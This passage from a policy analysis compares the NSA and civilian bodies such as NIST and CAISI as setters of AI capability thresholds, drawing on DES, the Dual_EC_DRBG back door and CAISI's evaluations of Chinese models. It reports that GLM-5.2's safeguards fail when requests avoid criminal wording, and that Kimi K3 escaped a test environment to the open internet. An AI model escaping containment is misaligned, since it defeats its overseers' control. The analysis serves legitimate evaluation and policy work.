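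It isn't clear what evidence the government had for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. An official gave Axios another reason for haste, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

Either reason could justify a short suspension, but not why cleared staff at Anthropic couldn't see the evidence, or why Commerce couldn't explain itself to Congress in a classified session, which the four House members had offered to hold. Lutnick's order also applied "until further notice", although an emergency measure could expire after a week or two unless someone renewed it and gave reasons. Congress is considering giving the commerce secretary an explicit emergency power.

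### What a prior threshold would have changed

With a capability threshold, the argument would have taken place before the launch, when a delay would have been far less disruptive than withdrawing a product already in wide use. Mythos 5 would presumably have crossed any sensible threshold for cyber ability, since Anthropic says it is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable is the same underlying model, so it would have crossed too.

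The two sides disagreed about whether Fable's safeguards were good enough, not about whether the underlying model was dangerous. A capability threshold can't settle that disagreement, which needs a separate standard for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right. Companies shouldn't set the passing score themselves, but an agreed scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June.

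With a named decision-maker, Anthropic would have known whose approval it needed, but this would have helped only if that approval bound the rest of the government. Trump's order doesn't give the NSA's director the authority to do that. Even if the classified benchmark had been ready in June and the director had reviewed Fable without objecting before its launch on Tuesday, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on Friday.

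## The NSA's earlier role in civilian encryption standards

The United States has had to choose before between the NSA and a civilian body, when it decided who should set standards for encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The civilian body was the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became NIST in 1988. The NSA helped make one civilian standard stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and it very probably put a back door in a second standard.

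### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1968 NBS began studying how to protect the government's unclassified data, and it asked the NSA for help. It asked the public for ciphers in 1973 and again in 1974. IBM submitted the winner, a descendant of a cipher it had supplied to a British bank for cash machines. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

The NSA's declassified history records that officials disagreed about whether to help at all. Some worried that a good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages the agency wanted to read. Others wanted better protection because the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting huge amounts of information from the phone calls of US agencies and defence firms. The officials who wanted better protection won. They then asked whether a cipher could be strong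 enough to stop everything except a massive brute-force attack, yet weak enough for someone with very expensive equipment to break.

A brute-force attack tries every possible key, so the work required depends on the key's length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. IBM started with 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. That leaves about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 256 times fewer than with 64 bits, so an attacker using the same machine would finish 256 times sooner.

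The agency also influenced the cipher's S-boxes, eight lookup tables that each turn six bits into four. DES uses them in each of its 16 rounds of scrambling. They are the only part of the cipher that an attacker can't undo with simple algebra, so a bad choice of tables would ruin the cipher's security.

The tables had to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that the public didn't yet know about. The attacker gets the target to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then tracks how that difference changes during encryption. DES mixes the same secret key into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference. If a table often turns one difference into another, the attacker can predict how the difference will change over many rounds and use this to work out the key.

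Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained how he and his colleagues at IBM had prevented this. For any input difference to a table, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference. The attacker's prediction therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of holding at each table it affects. If the tables act independently, a prediction that involves ten of them will hold less than once in a million tries. The best published version of the attack was impractical because it needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the target's own machine.

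IBM's team knew about the attack by 1974, but outside researchers didn't publish it until around 1990. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers. The secrecy hid one of the cipher's strengths, though critics suspected that it hid a trap door.

It isn't clear how much credit the NSA deserves for the tables. The agency's history says it worked closely with IBM to strengthen them, while the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the agency had "indirectly assisted" and that IBM had designed the cipher. The committee cleared the NSA of tampering but confirmed that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key.

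The real weakness of DES was its short key. At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought a machine to break DES would cost $10 million to $12 million and take six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Senate committee reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure for at least five to ten years. They were right, but banks and agencies kept using it for much longer. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

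Critics could challenge the key length in 1976 because the whole cipher was public. They had more trouble with the S-boxes. NBS's second workshop, held that September, covered the cipher's mathematics, and Branstad, Gait and Katzke reported on it. The participants concluded that DES was sound, according to the Senate committee, but some complained that they couldn't assess it fully without IBM's design criteria.

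NBS was also a weak check on the NSA because it had few experts. OTA, then Congress's technology research office, found that some NSA staff moved to NBS in the early 1970s to work on its new computer security programme. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* describes two of the project's leaders working with "their former NSA colleagues". This was a sensible way to get expertise quickly, but it meant that people trained by the NSA were judging the NSA's advice.

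The agency accepted a more limited role in a dispute over academic research. After an NSA employee warned researchers in 1977 that publishing papers on cryptography might break export law, the two sides negotiated a voluntary scheme. Researchers could send papers to a five-member board before publication, and NSA staff would hold a minority of the seats. Martin Hellman, a prominent critic of DES, voted for the scheme. The board asked for very few changes. The NSA has therefore helped review dangerous knowledge without controlling the decisions.

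### The Computer Security Act

President Jimmy Carter tried to split responsibility for protecting sensitive information, leaving national-security information with the NSA and assigning the rest to the Commerce Department. The NSA resisted throughout his term.

His successor, Ronald Reagan, moved power back towards the NSA in September 1984 with the White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It made the NSA the "new National Manager" for communications security, in the words of Cryptolog, the agency's internal magazine. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, wrote in a memo that appears in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* that the NSA had "engineered" the directive, which gave the agency's director responsibility for the security of all US information systems and removed NBS from the job.

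The Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), issued that October, extended the directive's system well beyond military secrets. Members of Congress feared that an intelligence agency would control access to civilian and even commercial data. A House committee argued that the NSA's habit of restricting information made it a poor choice to protect information unrelated to national security.

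Congress responded by passing the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988). The Act made NBS responsible for security standards on federal computers that held sensitive information, except for classified systems and certain military and intelligence systems. NBS had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only to the extent that NBS judged them suitable. The commerce secretary could then make the standards binding. The president could overrule the secretary but couldn't delegate that power, and had to notify Congress and publish the decision.

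The Act also created an advisory board of a chairman and twelve members. Eight members came from outside the federal government, and at least one of the other four had to come from the NSA.

Executive Order 14409 almost exactly reverses the 1987 arrangement, in which the civilian body decided and the NSA advised. For AI models, the NSA's director decides, and Commerce advises only on the benchmark. The 1987 Act also ensured that the public would find out if the president overruled the experts, whereas the NSA's director can reject advice on the AI threshold in private.

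NIST gave up some of its new independence almost immediately. In March 1989 its acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum of understanding with the NSA. Kammer told the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) that the memorandum provided a way to discuss conflicts between national security and civilian concerns. The text, reprinted in Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), begins by recognising NIST's responsibility under the Act. But it also set up a working group, with equal numbers from each agency, to review security techniques before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies couldn't agree, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and nothing could happen until it was resolved. In practice this let the NSA block a standard for a long time.

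The congressional auditor, GAO, warned that the memorandum might give the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended. An early test was a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Banisar (1993) quotes a July 1990 memo in which NIST's members of the working group told their director that the discussion had gone about as far as it could after 18 meetings in 13 months, and they wanted a decision. NIST proposed a signature standard in 1991, using an algorithm that came from the NSA.

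Congress had given NIST the right to say no, but NIST had neither the staff nor, it seems, the confidence to use it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

That weakness did more damage in the 2000s, in a standard for generating random numbers. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software uses a generator that starts from a secret internal value, called the state, and produces numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can predict the numbers that follow. In 2006 NIST published four approved generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

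Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can easily multiply such a point by a whole number. But given the original point and the result, nobody knows a practical way to find the number. If the current state is *s*, the generator does two things:

1. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the result.
2. It multiplies P by *s* and uses the result to make the next state.

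This is safe if P and Q are unrelated. But suppose that whoever chose them secretly picked a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. This person sees an output and reconstructs the point *s*Q, guessing the 16 missing bits if necessary, which takes at most about 65,000 tries. Multiplying that point by *d* gives:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The result reveals the generator's next state, and therefore all its later outputs. If a program uses those outputs to make encryption keys, the holder of *d* can work out the keys and read the messages. Nobody else can find *d* from P and Q, so only its holder can use the back door.

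The designers could have avoided this suspicion by deriving Q from a public procedure that ruled out a hidden *d*. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who was working on the standard, replied that Q was essentially a public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating Q another way and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. That private key would be *d*, but NIST still approved the generator.

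Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting one. The generator was much slower than the alternatives, and other researchers had already found that its output was slightly biased, so there was little reason to use it. NIST let developers generate their own constants, but a product had to use the published ones to get government certification.

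NIST kept the generator for six more years. In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and linked this effort to the 2006 standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in a widely used product. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015.

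Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency holds *d*. But the NSA supplied the constants, refused a safer way of choosing them, and reportedly paid to get the generator adopted. It's hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three.

A back door can also be useful to people it wasn't meant for. Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q. In 2015 the company disclosed that someone had altered its code, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with another, which would have let them read traffic that customers thought was private.

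In 2014 a committee that advises NIST asked seven outside experts to review what had gone wrong. They included Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA cipher, and the computer scientist Edward Felten. The review found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise. It recommended hiring more cryptographers and keeping better records of how NIST makes its decisions. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it needed to be able to evaluate and reject that advice.

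### An agency that attacks and defends

In all of these episodes, the NSA's job of protecting American systems conflicted with its job of breaking into foreign ones. The same software often runs in both places, so fixing a flaw to protect American systems also makes foreign systems harder to break into. If the NSA tells Microsoft about a Windows flaw, for example, it also helps protect its foreign targets and loses much of the value of having found the flaw first.

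The government has a procedure for this decision, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to the rules that the White House published in 2017, it works like this:

1. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The other agencies have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, a board discusses the flaw and can vote. Its members include the Commerce Department, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Defense Department, and a White House official chairs it.
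4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software maker, usually within seven working days. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

Sharing the decision about whether to disclose a software flaw is better than leaving it to the NSA alone, and it sometimes works well. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and publicly took credit for the discovery.

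But the NSA had reportedly used another Windows flaw for more than five years before it warned Microsoft, even though an earlier version of the disclosure process already existed. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and published it in April. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue against the many computers that still lacked the fix, disrupting hospitals across England.

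Confidentiality agreements with companies or foreign governments can also keep a flaw out of the normal review. No software maker or hospital sits on the board. The public learns very little about the results. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had previously decided to keep secret, but it didn't say how many it was still withholding.

AI testing could make this conflict more common. GPT-6 Astra found two unknown browser flaws while OpenAI was testing it. If a model did this during the NSA's classified test, the NSA would be the first to learn about the flaws and would have a working way to exploit them. The agency would gain more from testing more capable models, apart from any need to protect the public.

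### The December 2026 warning

The NSA's two missions came very close together on 2 December 2026, when the agency warned about weaknesses that AI companies had found in current encryption. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. An official declined to say which companies had found the weaknesses.

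This is strong evidence that the government needs the NSA's expertise. Someone has to judge whether a new mathematical result threatens a real system, how soon, and who needs to act first. The NSA employs many mathematicians who do this work and knows which military systems depend on the affected methods. A testing body without such people would have to rely on the companies' own assessments.

It is also the kind of discovery that an intelligence agency would most like to keep secret. CBS News describes how intelligence agencies around the world collect encrypted data they can't yet read, hoping to decrypt it later. The NSA warned that adversaries are doing this to Americans. But a weakness that exposes old American messages may also expose old foreign ones, and when a target upgrades its encryption, its messages become harder to read.

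The agency deserves credit for issuing a warning, but its choice was constrained because the companies already knew about the weaknesses and could have told others. Waiting was also risky. The joint statement predicts that such AI capabilities will spread to criminals and foreign adversaries, The Paypers reports, and they might then find the same weaknesses. As more models become able to find a flaw, keeping it secret becomes less valuable and more dangerous. That should push the disclosure process towards openness, if officials are honest about how quickly others will catch up.

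Some companies learned more than others. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that it had been briefed. "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. There may be good reasons to withhold the details, since publishing an attack before people can defend against it would be reckless.

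Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a different discovery by an unreleased version of Claude, a new approach to some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that outside cryptographers quickly assessed the work. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said that using it against this type of encryption would take an unrealistic amount of computing. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic hadn't found a better attack on the NIST-adopted standards themselves.

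Outsiders could explain within days why one discovery was not an emergency, but they couldn't do the same for the discovery behind the NSA's warning, even though it affects encryption already in use.

### What carries over to AI benchmarks

When encryption standards are published, outsiders can catch some of the NSA's mistakes and abuses, though not always quickly. Everyone could see that DES had a short key. Shumow and Ferguson could find the possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG without special access or the NSA's permission because NIST had published the algorithm and its constants. Outsiders couldn't examine a classified AI benchmark in this way.

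The comparison is limited because there is a better reason to keep test tasks private than there was to hide the design of DES. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, but a benchmark can lose its value if developers train their models on its tasks.

A badly placed AI threshold is also less directly harmful than a flawed encryption standard. Products that used Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST had approved, were immediately vulnerable, whereas the harm from a bad threshold depends on what officials and developers do next.

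As a spy agency, the NSA had an interest in weaker encryption standards, but it's also less obvious which way it would want to tilt an AI test. A low threshold could give it early access to more models for its own operations. But hospitals and software companies can also get covered models early, and they might use them to fix flaws that the NSA wants to exploit, which would be a reason for it to prefer a high threshold. Even if the NSA were honest, outsiders would have trouble telling, because it has incentives in both directions and the results are secret.

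The best idea to borrow from this history is the 1987 Act's division of labour, in which a civilian body had to consult the NSA but could reject its advice. A similar arrangement for AI thresholds would keep most of the benefit of the NSA's expertise while leaving the final decision to an agency whose work doesn't include exploiting flaws. But NIST had the power to reject the NSA's advice when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, so a civilian body that sets AI thresholds would need enough experts, and enough access to the evidence, to tell when the NSA is wrong.

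## The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to such a body. The Biden administration created it at NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the 2024 memorandum made it the lead for unclassified testing. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with Trump's order on terminology. Some of its work has continued through the name changes. Its partnership with Scale AI began under the first name, in February 2025 according to FedScoop, and produced a chemistry benchmark under the third.

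Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI, so a commerce secretary can rename the centre or redirect its work without congressional approval. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CAISI also belongs to NIST, a measurement agency that doesn't regulate products. NIST develops reliable product tests and writes standards that companies may adopt, but it can't order a company to withdraw a product. The Associated Press draws a contrast with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. CAISI runs the equivalent tests for AI and sometimes publishes the data, but it can't set standards that developers must meet.

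Because CAISI can't punish companies, a company takes less of a risk when it gives CAISI an unreleased model, so it may share more. But CAISI then depends on the company's goodwill.

### How CAISI tests a model

Five developers have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and later renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware describes the five as every major US frontier lab, a count that excludes Meta.

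CAISI announced the new agreements on 5 May and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers hadn't released. It also said that Lutnick had made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. Commerce soon deleted the announcement. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found an error page in its place on 11 May.

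Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters a lot for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because testers learn very little about whether a model could write an exploit when its public version refuses to. An attacker who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights can use abilities that the safeguards had blocked.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Those agencies give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes.

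A civilian lead can still involve the security agencies. Much of the case for the NSA rests on its knowledge of attackers and its secure facilities, and CAISI can draw on both while keeping charge of the evaluation. An intelligence analyst could write a task based on a secret flaw, watch a model attempt it on a classified network, and explain the result to CAISI's cleared staff. But CAISI says only that other agencies "may participate", which doesn't oblige them to, and an agency that wanted to run its own tests could keep its best material for those. CAISI also didn't state in its announcement how many of the 40 evaluations involved classified work, so outsiders can't tell whether this cooperation is routine or rare.

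### Testing GLM-5.2

CAISI has published only a small number of its evaluations, including at least five of Chinese models since September 2025, with American models as comparisons. The most detailed recent one is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, so CAISI could download the model and run it on its own cloud servers without permission.

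CAISI tested hacking with two benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. In ExploitBench, a model gets a vulnerable version of Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark includes 41 flaws, and the model earns credit through 16 markers, from crashing the program to taking full control of it. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles that require breaking into a practice system to find hidden text.

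CAISI tested software engineering with SWE-bench Verified, a public test of real bug fixes, and PortBench, its own private test in which a model rewrites a working program in another language. Other tests covered science and mathematics. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
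| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

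The two software tests show why a government might want private tasks. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had claimed that its model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination could explain the discrepancy, or PortBench might measure a skill that GLM-5.2 lacks. Either way, a buyer who read only Z.ai's figures would have overestimated the model.

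CAISI tested the safeguards separately by sending 30 obviously malicious requests for hacking help to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI simply gave it ten exploit-building tasks. The safeguards apparently respond to wording that sounds criminal, which an attacker could leave out.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. However, CAISI scored how willing and detailed the answers were, and didn't check whether they were correct. A confident, detailed but wrong answer about a pathogen would therefore count as a safeguard failure, though it might not help anyone make a weapon.

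### How CAISI compares models

To claim that one model is months behind another, CAISI has to combine scores from many tests into one number. It borrows a method from school exams called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

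Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the full table of results, then rescales the abilities so that a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The DeepSeek model's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it had performed as well as models only two months old.

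The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful if the model is much better at mathematics than at hacking. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate scale for hacking. CAISI says it chose the simple version of the method because it is easy to use and predicts results well.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The latest evaluation that CAISI is known to have published is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came out on 23 July and was updated on 12 August. The two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the first results appeared just before anyone could download a permanent copy.

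Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench by making progress on many of the 41 tasks, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did this in 20 tasks on average. Someone comparing only overall scores might credit Kimi K3 with a moderate ability to build exploits and miss this difference.

The institutes also tested K3 in a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to attack. They added that the simulation has no active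 defenders, that the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and that the designers deliberately left a path through the network.

A statement like this is useful to anyone who has to set a threshold because it describes the harm, the evidence for it, and the reasons the test might exaggerate the danger. But the institutes measured what K3 could do when instructed, which is only part of the risk. Khanna (2026) wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the same model escaped from another organisation's test environment in August and reached the open internet.

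### Objections to the method

CAISI took three steps in its DeepSeek evaluation that help address the suspicion that the US Commerce Department would pick tests on which American models win. It says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own reported scores to check that it was running the model properly. And it published a finding favorable to DeepSeek, whose model cost less to use than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

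That is a fairly good reply, but it would be better if CAISI published the list of tests in advance, since outsiders currently have to take its word. The list also changes. The May evaluation included a test of abstract reasoning that doesn't appear in the GLM-5.2 scores, and ExploitBench was new in July. CAISI may have had a good reason for the swap, since ExploitBench is obviously relevant to hacking, but the July report doesn't give one.

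CAISI's scores generally show what a model can do when testers make a moderate effort to elicit its capabilities, and a hostile government would try harder. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores, which it attributes to differences in instructions, tools and computing budget. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written. CAISI also left each model's trained-in refusals in place, although people who download an open-weight model can remove them. This probably made little difference to the hacking results, since GLM-5.2 didn't refuse the exploit tasks.

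The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in its joint report with the UK. Neither report explains the difference, which is larger than the stated margin of error would suggest. The difference hardly affects the claim that GLM-5.2 is well behind the best American models, but it would put the model below a 23% threshold in one report and above it in the other.

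The institutes published both numbers, so outsiders can spot this discrepancy, which they couldn't do with the NSA's benchmark. CAISI has also shown that a government can keep some of its tests private and still publish a hacking score for a powerful American model tested with its outer safeguards switched off.

### Money, leadership and publication

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That is about half of one per cent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST, and it has to cover both building and running tests. The NSA's reported spending on AI testing is far larger. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

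The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and removed him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected someone else, and that an official said only that it had decided on a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that he was removed because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, this is a bad sign for any body that has to judge frontier models, because many of the people who understand them best have worked for the companies that make them.

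His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director less than a month earlier, took over as acting director. The department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it still hadn't in early November.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's order on AI testing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after that, so the instruction may have applied only to American models, or officials may have made exceptions. No later evaluation is publicly known, and the Associated Press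 wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI has continued other work, including helping to build the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in late October.

Members of both parties have objected. Senator Budd argued in his June letter that CAISI's findings help outside researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, made a narrower complaint in August. Trump's own AI plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. CAISI included such an "alignment score" in its November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, but its summer reports contain nothing similar.

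Khanna's complaint shows how easily officials can shape what the public learns by choosing which tests to leave out, without changing any scores.

### Closer to the White House

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report by The Information that the administration would move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

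Critics worry that political staff could soften or withhold results that embarrass the AI industry. Informal reporting increases that risk because it leaves less of a record of who asked for a change.

Others think the move could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. This argument has some merit, since keeping its distance didn't help CAISI much in May, when it had to delete its announcement of the new testing agreements. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce prompted the move.

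Another benefit is that CAISI's officials would now work for two of the people whom the NSA's director must consult before making a determination. If the officials thought the NSA had used too few attempts or a badly designed task, Cairncross could say so during that consultation, which NIST has no right to join.

But the two advisers could also leave it out. They serve a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI and whose aides wanted faster releases, so they might not pass on a warning that would delay a release. CAISI may have more influence but less freedom to disagree, and the public couldn't tell which had mattered more. To increase CAISI's influence without limiting its freedom to disagree, officials could give it a formal right to advise the NSA's director and to publish an unclassified version of its advice.

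### Whether the record counts against civilian bodies

Someone who favours the NSA could argue that a civilian body has already had its chance, and that CAISI shouldn't be trusted with a decision about dangerous technology because it is small, has no permanent director, and now says little in public.

Most of these problems, though, came from Congress and political officials rather than from CAISI's civilian status. Congress set the budget, and political officials chose and removed the directors and told the centre to stop publishing. They could do much the same to a security agency, and Trump fired the NSA's director in April 2025. The technical work, which CAISI's own staff control, looks competent and even impressive for its budget. The record is therefore good evidence against giving the job to a body with little money, no statute and leaders whom officials can dismiss in a week, but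 much weaker evidence against civilian bodies in general.

A statute alone wouldn't fix this. CISA has a statute and still shrank, and NIST had one when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG. A civilian body also needs money for its own experts and a director who can publish unwelcome results without being fired.

The sceptic is still right that money for security agencies is easier to get in Washington. In the same spring that CAISI was operating on $10 million, the White House approved the intelligence agencies' $9 billion chip request. Security agencies also have powerful committees and a huge defence budget behind them, while few voters have heard of NIST. If this pattern holds, a civilian body will tend to be weaker in practice, even if it looks sensible in principle. People who want a civilian body to decide should say where its money and protection will come from, because it won't get them through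 the usual politics.

CAISI was open only when officials allowed it to be, and only a legal duty to publish would change that. Its record is therefore also evidence against the claim, which its supporters sometimes make, that civilian testing is open by nature.

### The jobs CAISI does

Of the six jobs, CAISI mainly does two, building tests and running them. It also helps name the harm, because it decides which dangerous skills to test and how to describe them. And it checks some of the developers' work. For example, it found that DeepSeek's model looked half a year more advanced on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's.

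It doesn't attach consequences. When Commerce forced Fable 5 offline, the order came from Lutnick, not from CAISI.

CAISI also doesn't set a binding cut-off. It reports that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, but it doesn't say whether that level of ability is too dangerous, and no law or order directs it to.

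## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom's counterpart to CAISI has about eight times the budget. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its researchers work inside a civilian ministry but have close ties to the intelligence and cyber-security agencies, and they publish many of their results. The institute has no legal right to test a model and no power to stop a release.

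### Staff, money and security links

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocated the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26. In a 2026 job advert, the institute said it had about 200 staff, led jointly by a director and a chief research officer.

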